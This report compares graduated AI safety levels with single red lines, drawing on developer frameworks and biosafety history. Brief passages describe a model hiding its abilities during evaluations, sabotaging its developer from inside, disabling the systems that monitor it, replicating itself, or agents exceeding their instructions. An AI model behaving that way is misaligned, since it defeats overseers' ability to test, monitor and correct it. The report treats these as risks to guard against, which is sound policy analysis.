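# Graduated safety levels and single red lines in AI risk policy

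## What is the difference between a ladder of safety levels and a red line?

Developers of the most capable AI models, and some of the governments that regulate them, decide how to treat a model based on what it can do. A ladder is a graded scheme in which each higher tier of capability or risk requires stronger safeguards. A red line is a single threshold that nobody may cross, or at which a developer must stop, with no further tier above it. If a model offers no more help with biology than a textbook, anyone may use it. If it could coach an amateur through making a pathogen, a ladder might require its developer to add filters and guards, whereas a red line might forbid anyone to build it.

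A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on catastrophic risk from its most capable models, and it is usually a ladder. In September 2023, the AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a ladder. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) proposed red lines for governments to enforce. Policymakers then had two templates, which can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

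### The conditional commitment

Most of these frameworks rest on a conditional promise: if a model can do X, then Y must be in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by someone who helped to develop the idea, adds that the developer will delay release or further development if it needs the time to get Y ready. X is a capability threshold, meaning a stated ability that triggers a required response once a model reaches it. Y is a set of safeguards, meaning measures that reduce the risk from a model of given capability: filters against misuse, monitoring, protection of the model's weights. (Weights are the numbers that training produces. Whoever copies them has the model.)

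The primer's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. A model crosses the threshold if its interactive advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, meaning above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The developer of such a model may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release or even store the model until it can.

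The example needs both safeguards because a thief who has the weights can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early description of the approach by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the response to crossing a threshold depends on which safeguard is missing. A developer that cannot prevent misuse must keep the model out of use, even inside the company. A developer that cannot protect the weights must avoid building more models with such abilities until its security improves.

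Developers try to measure X as if the safeguards were absent. Anthropic (2023) reasoned that anyone could almost certainly remove a model's safety training for less than 1 percent of what the model cost to train, so the threshold had to be based on the model's underlying knowledge and ability. OpenAI (2023), in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, planned to score each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. Measured this way, a filter lowers the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, but it never takes a model back below a capability threshold. Most of the disagreement between the two designs is about whether a developer may proceed because of that lower risk, which a ladder allows and a red line drawn on capability does not.

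### Thresholds in a series, and thresholds on their own

Anthropic's first policy is the standard example of a ladder. The company named its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASL), after laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and required nothing. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, which might supply some weapons-related information but too unreliably to be useful in practice. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and it required Anthropic to harden its security against non-state thieves and have experts attack the model's defences before release. Each tier added its measures to those of the tier below. Anthropic wrote of the policy's purpose that "our goal is not to prohibit development of these models".

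IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about the other four. These are separate dangers rather than successive tiers, and each has a single threshold. The signatories put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross any of them.

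Red lines differ in what they forbid. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI site that gives its authors' own views, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" and separates forbidden uses from forbidden behaviours. One of its behavioural lines would require a system to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, however a user tries to trick it. A model that has the knowledge but never gives it out would respect that line but violate one drawn on capability. In principle, then, a developer could comply with a behavioural line by improving safeguards, without removing the model's knowledge. But the essay says developers of current language models "probably" cannot prove that they comply.

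### Three responses to a crossing

The word "pause" is too broad in this debate. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer might upgrade the safeguards and continue, make a conditional pause that ends when the required safeguards are in place, or stop with no stated way to resume.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if tests showed a model close to the next safety tier and that tier's security measures already existed, staff would make sure the measures were active and continue training. If the measures did not exist, training would pause while staff checked whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, training would resume only after the company had defined the next tier and put its security measures in place. If a model had already overshot a tier, staff would immediately lock down its weights, and senior executives would decide whether the danger merited deleting them.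 Deletion would be final for that model but would not end the programme, since the company planned to revise the policy afterwards to prevent a repeat.

A policy can sound like a red line and still be conditional, if good enough safeguards would let work resume. METR suggested an "indefinite pause", lasting until protective measures had made sufficient progress, for AI that could cause human extinction. In the voluntary commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which Carnegie Endowment reproduces, AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if mitigations cannot keep its risks below a set threshold.

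OpenAI's September 2026 pause in training its most advanced models was also conditional. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra to take more time to meet its safety standards. The training pause followed incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and it shows that a developer can stop without a threshold that requires it to. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its own policy leaves it free to pause whenever it sees fit.

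A strict red line implies a permanent stop. The IDAIS statement contains no procedure for making a system acceptable again after it breaches a line. A conditional pause comes with written conditions for ending it, but an outsider could not tell the two apart on the day a system crosses the line, because training halts in both cases.

### Four design choices

A ladder of safety levels sets several thresholds for each danger, and a developer that reaches one must strengthen its safeguards. A red line is a single threshold at which the developer must stop. Anthropic's 2023 ladder had no upper limit, because the company had not yet defined the higher tiers, whereas a red line is itself the limit.

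Under the early company ladders, the company decided when work could resume. OpenAI gave the decision to its leadership but let its board reverse it, and Anthropic required its board to approve any change to the policy. Proponents of red lines want an outside judge. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers must demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the lines. OpenAI also wants people outside the company to have a say in one case, fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people in charge. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes it as saying that this should not go ahead "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must depend partly on "informed democratic choices".

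Who makes the judgment matters even more when a policy has an escape clause, which lets a developer relax its commitments, usually because a competitor has not matched them. METR proposed a clause that would let a developer keep scaling if it believed that other companies' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted the alternatives, but the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its work was no longer safe. The developer would still decide for itself when to use the clause.

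### One model under both designs

Suppose a company trains four versions of a model called Heron, each more useful than the last to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The ladder in this example is the four tiers that OpenAI published in 2023. The red line is a rule that no model may give substantial help to people with only basic training, which puts the line at the start of OpenAI's "high" tier.

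The first Heron is about as useful as a search engine ("low"), and the company releases it under either design. The second gives existing experts meaningfully better help, such as tacit laboratory knowledge or the names of suppliers ("medium"). OpenAI's rules allowed release at this tier, and the red line allows it too, provided the company shows that Heron falls short of the line.

The third Heron can help anyone who has taken an introductory biology course to create a biological threat, which rates "high", and the two policies now lead to different decisions. Under the ladder, the company tightens security around the weights and withholds the model until safeguards bring its score back down to "medium". Restricting access to trusted customers might be enough. The company can keep working on the next version meanwhile, since OpenAI's rules allowed further development at "high". Under the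 red line, the company does not release the third Heron, however good the filters are, and stops developing the model.

The fourth Heron could help anyone create a known threat, so it scores "critical". At this level, the ladder requires the company to pause development of more capable versions unless safeguards bring the score down to "high" or below. If everyone had obeyed the red line, the fourth Heron would not have been built.

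A ladder can be stricter than a single red line, because a red line places no requirements on models that fall short of it. If the red line were moved up to "critical", it would allow the third Heron to be sold without filters, while the ladder would still require them.

Real tests would also rarely give such a clear result for Heron. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to establish that the risk was high. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity" and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. That precaution was tolerable on a ladder, where a false alarm leads to some unnecessary filters and security work. At a red line, the same false alarm would mean giving up the whole model, and a missed crossing would mean that something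 forbidden already exists.

### Mixed schemes

The number of thresholds in a policy is not enough to tell which design it follows. Carnegie's worked example has a single threshold but is still an upgrade rule, with a pause as a fallback. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four tiers but included a stop on development near the top.

| Scheme | Thresholds for each danger | What a crossing requires | Top | Who may permit resumption |
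|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Several, with more to follow | Stronger safeguards, or a pause until they exist | None defined | The company; its board approves policy changes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Three, dividing four tiers | No release above "medium" and no further development above "high", counting safeguards | "Critical" | Company leadership; the board may overrule |
| Carnegie Endowment's example | One | Misuse prevention and secure weights, or a pause until they exist | No further tier | The company, or a regulator if it adopts the rule |
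| IDAIS, 2024 | One | No crossing at all | The line itself | Regulators enforce the line; no way back stated |

Better safeguards could lift the stop in OpenAI's framework, but a graded scheme can also end in a flat ban. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits certain uses in its "unacceptable risk" tier, including public social scoring. Campaigners for red lines may also want to keep the ladders. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, is an appeal to governments for lines that build on companies' voluntary commitments and enforce them.

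Limits that sound like red lines can also work as levels on a ladder, as in a proposal from OpenAI's two leaders. InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that they had proposed shared limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could move as confidence in safety techniques grew, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass one. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits.

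## What did AI policy borrow from biosafety levels?

Anthropic says it loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels (BSL), the US government's standards for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Microbiologists have used graded containment since the 1970s. They have also had to decide what to do about experiments that no existing laboratory could safely contain. An AI developer faces the same problem if its models become too dangerous for its safeguards to contain.

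### What each level requires

Each of the four biosafety levels combines working practices, safety equipment and building design, and adds to the requirements of the level below, as the trade magazine Lab Manager explains. The example organisms appear in Labster's *Summary of biosafety level*, a teaching resource.

| Level | What the laboratory needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | An open bench and basic good practice, such as washing hands | Harmless strains of *E. coli* |
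| BSL-2 | Restricted access, lab coats and gloves, and a safety cabinet for work that could splash or create airborne droplets | Hepatitis B virus |
| BSL-3 | A safety cabinet for all open work with the organism, respiratory protection where needed, and air that flows into the laboratory | The tuberculosis bacterium |
| BSL-4 | An isolated facility with filtered exhaust, where staff wear air-supplied suits or work through sealed cabinets | Ebola virus |

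ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, from an association of biosafety professionals, describes two laboratory designs for handling BSL-4 organisms. In a suit laboratory, staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply. In a cabinet laboratory, they do all the work inside safety cabinets, which are sealed, ventilated workspaces that filter the air leaving them. Both kinds of laboratory keep the air pressure lower inside than outside, so a leak draws air in.

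A biosafety level describes a laboratory and how people work in it. The organism has a separate rating, called its risk group or hazard group. Labster's *Hazard group* lists four. Group 1 organisms are unlikely to cause disease. Group 2 organisms can make people ill but are unlikely to spread to the community. Group 3 organisms cause serious disease and might spread, though a treatment usually exists. Group 4 organisms cause serious disease, spread easily and usually have no treatment.

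Biosafety levels and risk groups both run from 1 to 4, so people easily confuse them. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*, a laboratory safety guide, warns that biosafety levels "correlate with but do not equate to" risk groups. A technician who grows tuberculosis bacteria in bulk and spins them in a centrifuge, which can throw droplets into the air, needs more protection than one who runs a genetic test on a small sample. The two jobs may therefore require different levels of containment, even though the organism's risk group is the same.

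### A ladder that began with a pause

Graded containment for genetic engineering began as a way to end a moratorium. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The letter urged scientists not to start two types of experiment, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards (Berg, Baltimore et al., 1974). According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to consider, among other questions, whether to end the moratorium.

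Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference decided that most work on recombinant DNA should go ahead behind suitable barriers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear lab coats and could not eat or smoke in the laboratory. The next level also banned pipetting by mouth. At the highest level, staff passed through airlocks, changed their clothes and showered on leaving. The scientists also wanted biological barriers, meaning bacteria and carrier DNA that could barely survive or spread outside the laboratory. As these improved, a laboratory might relax its physical containment.

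The participants matched experiments to levels without knowing how dangerous the experiments were. For instance, they assigned DNA from mammals and birds to moderate containment because it might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Berg and colleagues called these assignments interim. They thought standards should start high, then move up or down as scientists learned more.

Asilomar also had a category called "Experiments to be Deferred". It covered cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of culture containing recombinant DNA that could make harmful products. Nobody was to do this work "at this time" with the containment then available. Asilomar's scheme therefore combined graduated levels with a conditional prohibition above them, since better containment could allow a deferred experiment to be assigned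 to a level.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into stricter guidelines in June 1976, according to the government notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines had four levels of physical containment, which the National Library of Medicine describes as running from P1, a laboratory with standard equipment, to P4, one specially designed for potentially epidemic pathogens. Each type of experiment also required a level of biological containment, as Talbot (1983) explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, so researchers had to meet requirements on both scales.

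The 1976 guidelines also listed forbidden work. They barred researchers from releasing organisms containing recombinant DNA into the environment "at the present time". That wording allowed for later exceptions, and in 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. The guidelines bound only NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded, so a privately funded company could ignore them.

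The first US biosafety manual followed in 1984 and extended graded containment to work with infectious organisms generally. Its two principles were containment and risk assessment, according to a later edition, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL)* (2007), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH. The manual has never been a regulation in its own right. In the foreword to the current edition, *BMBL* 6th Edition, the editors call it advisory, although they recognise that some people use it as a rulebook.

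### Why the World Health Organization moved away from fixed levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) organised the first three editions of its biosafety manual around risk groups and biosafety levels, but changed its approach in 2020. According to the *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), the old scheme had led people to think that an organism's risk group directly determined the laboratory's level, when the danger also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. Most of the recent laboratory infections that WHO considered came from human factors, such as missing protective equipment or poor training, rather than engineering failures, so an expensive building does little to prevent them.

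Cost was another reason. If every laboratory that handles a given organism must have the same facilities, a clinic in a poor country may be unable to offer a test it could run safely with simpler precautions. WHO wanted measures that were proportionate to the work and affordable for laboratories to maintain.

Under the new approach, a laboratory estimates how likely an accident is and how bad the consequences would be, then decides whether that risk is acceptable. Every laboratory must meet a set of core requirements. If these leave too much risk, the laboratory adds heightened control measures suited to the work. Maximum containment measures are for very high-risk work, where an escape could be catastrophic. WHO still has three tiers, and the top one is still a detailed list of requirements. The main change is that a laboratory determines its tier by assessing the work instead of looking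 up the organism.

If the assessment finds that the residual risk is still unacceptable, the laboratory must add more measures or give up the activity. A shortage of money does not justify accepting more risk. But beyond what national law requires, the organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, and WHO expected the results to vary considerably from one laboratory to another. This flexibility makes inspection harder, because an inspector can check a list of equipment more easily than a judgment about acceptable risk.

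The US manual kept its four levels but also treats risk assessment as the core principle. Anthropic later took a similar approach to AI. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

### Stops imposed from outside

A biosafety level specifies how to contain an experiment but doesn't address whether anyone should do it. In 2011, research teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Both worked in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories. Some critics argued that the containment was too weak, and others thought nobody should have made such a virus in any laboratory.

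In October 2014, after accidents at US federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for certain gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered projects that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Officials asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, once the health department had a process for weighing the risks and benefits of such projects before funding them.

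President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and to suspend other federally funded work of this kind until a new oversight policy was ready.

Neither stop depended on a laboratory failing to meet its biosafety level, so even a team working at BSL-4 could have lost its funding. The 2014 measure was a conditional pause in this report's sense, but the condition for ending it was a new way of approving projects, rather than better containment as at Asilomar. Like the 1976 guidelines, a funding pause does not cover researchers who have other sources of money.

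### How well does the analogy hold?

BSL-4 laboratories already exist, so a scientist who wants to study Ebola can find out what kind of building the work requires and use one that others have tested. Even in 1975, Asilomar's highest level described a type of facility that engineers had already designed for highly infectious organisms. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic was still preparing its ASL-3 safeguards and had not defined ASL-4. It warned that meeting the higher levels might require technical breakthroughs, because developers generally could not yet produce positive evidence that a model was safe.

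An AI developer may well reach a tier before the safeguards for it are ready, which makes pausing much more important than it is in an ordinary laboratory. Anthropic's policy therefore included a conditional pause, and the company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one. The scientists at Asilomar did something similar when they deferred certain experiments.

The two fields also differ in how much people know in advance. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that scientists have already identified. Anthropic acknowledged that its higher levels covered systems nobody had built, and compared the policy to "building the airplane while flying it". In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI summit, Anthropic asked readers to imagine that each new model of car might spontaneously gain a dangerous power, such as firing a rocket boost.

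Biologists can usually look up an organism's risk group before working with it, but AI developers have to at least partly train a model to find out what it can do. Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). It designed the tests so that a model would fail them about a sixfold increase in effective compute before reaching the real threshold. Because this margin is larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that barely passed one test should fail the next before it becomes too dangerous.

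This margin is reliable only if the tests are accurate. Anthropic thought a future model with dangerous goals might realise it was being tested and hide its abilities, which a virus cannot do. Biologists sometimes handle samples from an outbreak of unknown cause, and WHO advises them to treat everything as infectious. This is a special case in biology, whereas every new frontier AI model is partly unknown.

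The hazard in AI also keeps growing. A frozen stock of Ebola virus will be about as dangerous next year as it is today, but AI companies try to make each model more capable than the last. The closest parallel in biology is gain-of-function research, where scientists themselves may create the greater hazard. The US government felt it had to impose a stop there that was not part of the biosafety levels.

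A finished model can become more dangerous if someone finds a better way to use its abilities. Under the 2023 policy, if Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a released model, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. A model could also move down a tier, for example if the world's defences against biological weapons improved. But Anthropic would not count a model as safer just because competitors had released equally dangerous ones.

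A more basic difference is the purpose of the safeguards. A high-containment laboratory tries to keep its organism inside, while an AI company sells access to its model. Anthropic's protection of its model weights resembles biosafety, but BSL-4 offers no guidance on preventing misuse by customers, because BSL-4 laboratories do not supply pathogens such as Ebola virus to the public.

Biosafety's clearest advantage is inspection, but only for some laboratories. The US manual is advisory, and NIH's guidelines apply to laboratories through their funding. But US law requires laboratories holding the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, to register with the government and accept federal inspections. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on a member of its own staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body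 that helps choose the board. No outside inspector had the power to stop work. By 2026, Anthropic had promised a third-party review about once a year, but Anthropic commissions it. The review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

### The case for borrowing it anyway

Anthropic borrowed the rule that precautions should rise with the danger, so that low-risk work can continue without the burdens of the top tier. It never claimed that AI models behave like pathogens, and the rule can be useful even if the hazards have little else in common. Participants at the Asilomar conference used the same rule to restart most of their research while holding back the experiments that worried them most.

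Anthropic's 2023 policy also formally kept the distinction between a hazard and its containment. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that "ASL-3" primarily meant a set of safety measures, just as "BSL-3" does. But it also allowed the looser phrase "ASL-3 model", which makes it easy to confuse the two, a problem WHO had tried to end in biology three years earlier. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved "ASL" for safeguards and gave capability thresholds their own name.

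The best argument for the analogy comes from 1975 rather than from a modern BSL-4 laboratory. Berg and colleagues wrote that year that their ignorance compelled them to be cautious. They relied partly on safer bacteria that scientists were still developing, and they expected to revise their categories regularly. They still produced usable graduated safety levels, so Anthropic's lack of knowledge in 2023 was not by itself a reason to abandon that approach.

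How reassuring this is depends on why recombinant DNA research went well. When Talbot reviewed the guidelines in 1983, the risks were still hypothetical. The safety levels may have prevented accidents, or there may have been little to prevent. If there was little to prevent, we can learn little from their record about a hazard that is real and growing. The scientists of 1975 also had an easier task in one respect, because they could list the experiments they wanted to defer, while Anthropic could only guess which models beyond ASL-3 would require it to stop.

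## How many tiers do AI developers use, and why did the numbers change?

Anthropic never clearly defined the level above ASL-3, and in February 2026 it stopped listing the safeguards that future levels would need. OpenAI began with four tiers in December 2023 and kept only the top two in April 2025. By July 2026 both companies had separate thresholds for each danger, with at most two per danger.

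Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the AI policy institute GovAI. Anthropic and OpenAI publish changelogs that give reasons for most of their revisions.

| Date | Framework | Tiers or thresholds | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Definitions of ASL-1 to ASL-3; ASL-4 and above to follow | First version |
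| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Low, medium, high and critical for each danger | First version |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | ASLs for safeguards only; a separate list of capability thresholds | To match safeguards to specific abilities |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Two thresholds for AI research and an extra one for weapons; no promise to define the next level in advance | Thresholds do not fall into natural groups |
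| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | High and Critical | Low and medium played no part in operations |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | One threshold for AI research; no lists of safeguards for future levels | Lists are too rigid, and some commitments make sense only if competitors match them |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage, one for automated research | Same number; a clearer definition of automated research |
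| August 2026 | OpenAI, rewrite announced | High and Critical, still in use in November | Models were approaching or reaching Critical |

OpenAI cut its named tiers from four to two, but it removed only one of the three boundaries between them, the one between low and medium. The two remaining thresholds still sort models into three groups, though the lowest group no longer has a name.

The number of tiers also depends on whether a company rates the whole model or each dangerous ability. Suppose a model is very good at hacking but weak in biology. If its developer gives it a single level, its hacking ability determines that level, and the model may get filters against biological misuse that it doesn't need. If the developer rates each ability separately, the model can be in the top tier for hacking and below every threshold for biology. OpenAI has rated dangers separately since 2023. Anthropic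 started with levels for whole models and changed its approach a year later.

### From levels for models to thresholds for abilities

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to write the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so that the definitions would stay one level ahead of the models. For example, it had to decide what would count as ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model.

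Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication, meaning they could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic explained that it had chosen this threshold partly to have one in place while it worked out what the threats were. It now thought that the abilities it had first considered did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", at which staff would test the model further and speed up their work on safeguards.

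In the same revision, Anthropic reserved "ASL" for safeguards so it could respond to a specific ability instead of placing the whole model in a broad category. It also added a threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development, because rapid progress might outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks.

Anthropic also stopped trying to measure the distance between tiers precisely. In a review of its first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of its three-monthly tests three days late and that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the planned sixfold margin before a threshold. It also found that the three-month schedule had led staff to prioritize frequent tests over good ones, so it extended the interval to six months. It dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the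 margin should be, and required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. A system with many closely spaced tiers would need more precise tests than Anthropic thought it had.

The number of thresholds then went up in March 2025, when Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also added a weapons threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme.

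In the same update, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Anthropic's own labels illustrate the problem. It called the entry-level researcher threshold "AI R&D-4", but the matching security standard was ASL-3. The same standard applied to CBRN-3, a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's main worry with CBRN-3 was that many users would get around the model's filters, while with AI R&D-4 it worried that an AI system would sabotage the company from the inside. A model could reach either threshold without being near the other, so there was no reason to expect it to move from level 3 to level 4 all at once.

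This is a good argument against using a single scale for every danger, but a weaker one against planning ahead, since Anthropic could have promised to define the next threshold for each danger separately. It had just defined such thresholds for weapons and AI research, but it no longer had to define further ones.

### Why Anthropic stopped writing future levels

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy set out safeguards for two levels beyond its models' current abilities. Version 3.0 covered only the next level, according to Williams and Freund. Part of what Anthropic removed was a set of ASL-4 standards that the earlier policy had referred to but never clearly defined.

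Anthropic said it stopped listing safeguards for future levels because it had found such lists too rigid. In October 2024 it had already replaced many of the specific ASL-3 controls with broader standards that the controls had to meet. Version 3.0 went further and described the argument that a developer should be able to make. For the lower weapons threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing its weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For the higher threshold, the argument must also cover well-resourced groups.

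An argument can cover safeguards invented after the company wrote the policy, but it is harder for an outsider to check than a list. WHO made the same trade-off when it moved away from fixed biosafety levels. Anthropic acknowledged that developers might have very different views of good risk assessment.

Anthropic also cited competition, saying that if it slowed down to add costly safeguards and its competitors did not, the least careful developers would set the pace. It therefore moved its most demanding measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. These measures included protecting model weights from theft by state-level attackers, which is Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund report another concern, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive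 not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive work or even a pause.

Rigidity explains why Anthropic stopped writing lists of controls, but not why it would no longer commit unilaterally to the stronger protection. That decision depended on the argument about competition, which would apply to a policy with any number of tiers.

Version 3.0 also merged the two AI research thresholds into one, at roughly the position of the higher one. Anthropic had promised to write an "affirmative case" when a model crossed the lower threshold, explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. The timing looks bad because two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. However, the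 company had already published a report on the sabotage risks from that model, and the new policy requires regular Risk Reports that may contain some of the same analysis.

### One threshold, several definitions

The merged threshold was still hard to define. In February 2026, Anthropic set it at the point where AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress in capabilities.

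In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. To double the rate of progress, they would have to fit two such years into one, and effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the yearly growth factor from 9 to 18 would fall far short of this, and doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve it either.

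By July, another question had come up, which was whether a model would cross the threshold if AI tools sped up research enormously while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. A model also crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

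Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still has two successive thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapon and a higher one for new kinds. Above the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt much stronger security, but Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It still uses the term "ASL" for safeguards it already has in place.

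### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced four tiers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical.

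The two names have a separate definition for each danger in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the safeguards at High differ too.

| Danger | High | Critical | Safeguards at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people | Security, plus measures against misuse before release |
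| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | Security, measures against misuse, and measures against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research | Security |

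A misaligned model is one that might cause harm on its own initiative. At the High level, OpenAI requires protection against misaligned models only for cybersecurity, because a model that can hack might also disable the systems that monitor it. An outsider therefore cannot tell from "High" alone which safeguards a model needs.

OpenAI also removed entire categories of danger from the scheme. To have its own thresholds, a danger now had to meet five criteria: OpenAI had to be able to identify a plausible route to harm and measure the relevant capability, and the harm had to be severe, newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion, which it had previously rated, did not meet these criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological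 weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information.

A company can stop using tiers for a risk and still include that risk in its legal commitments. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets requirements in California and the EU. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", which overlaps with the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

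### Did the lower tiers do any work?

OpenAI explained in its changelog that low and medium "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". Every model was at least low, and any reasonably capable one would probably reach medium. OpenAI was willing to release models in either tier, so the boundary between them made no practical difference.

OpenAI's rules previously allowed it to release a model only if the residual risk was medium or lower (Fortune, 2025). The 2025 framework instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's top management decides.

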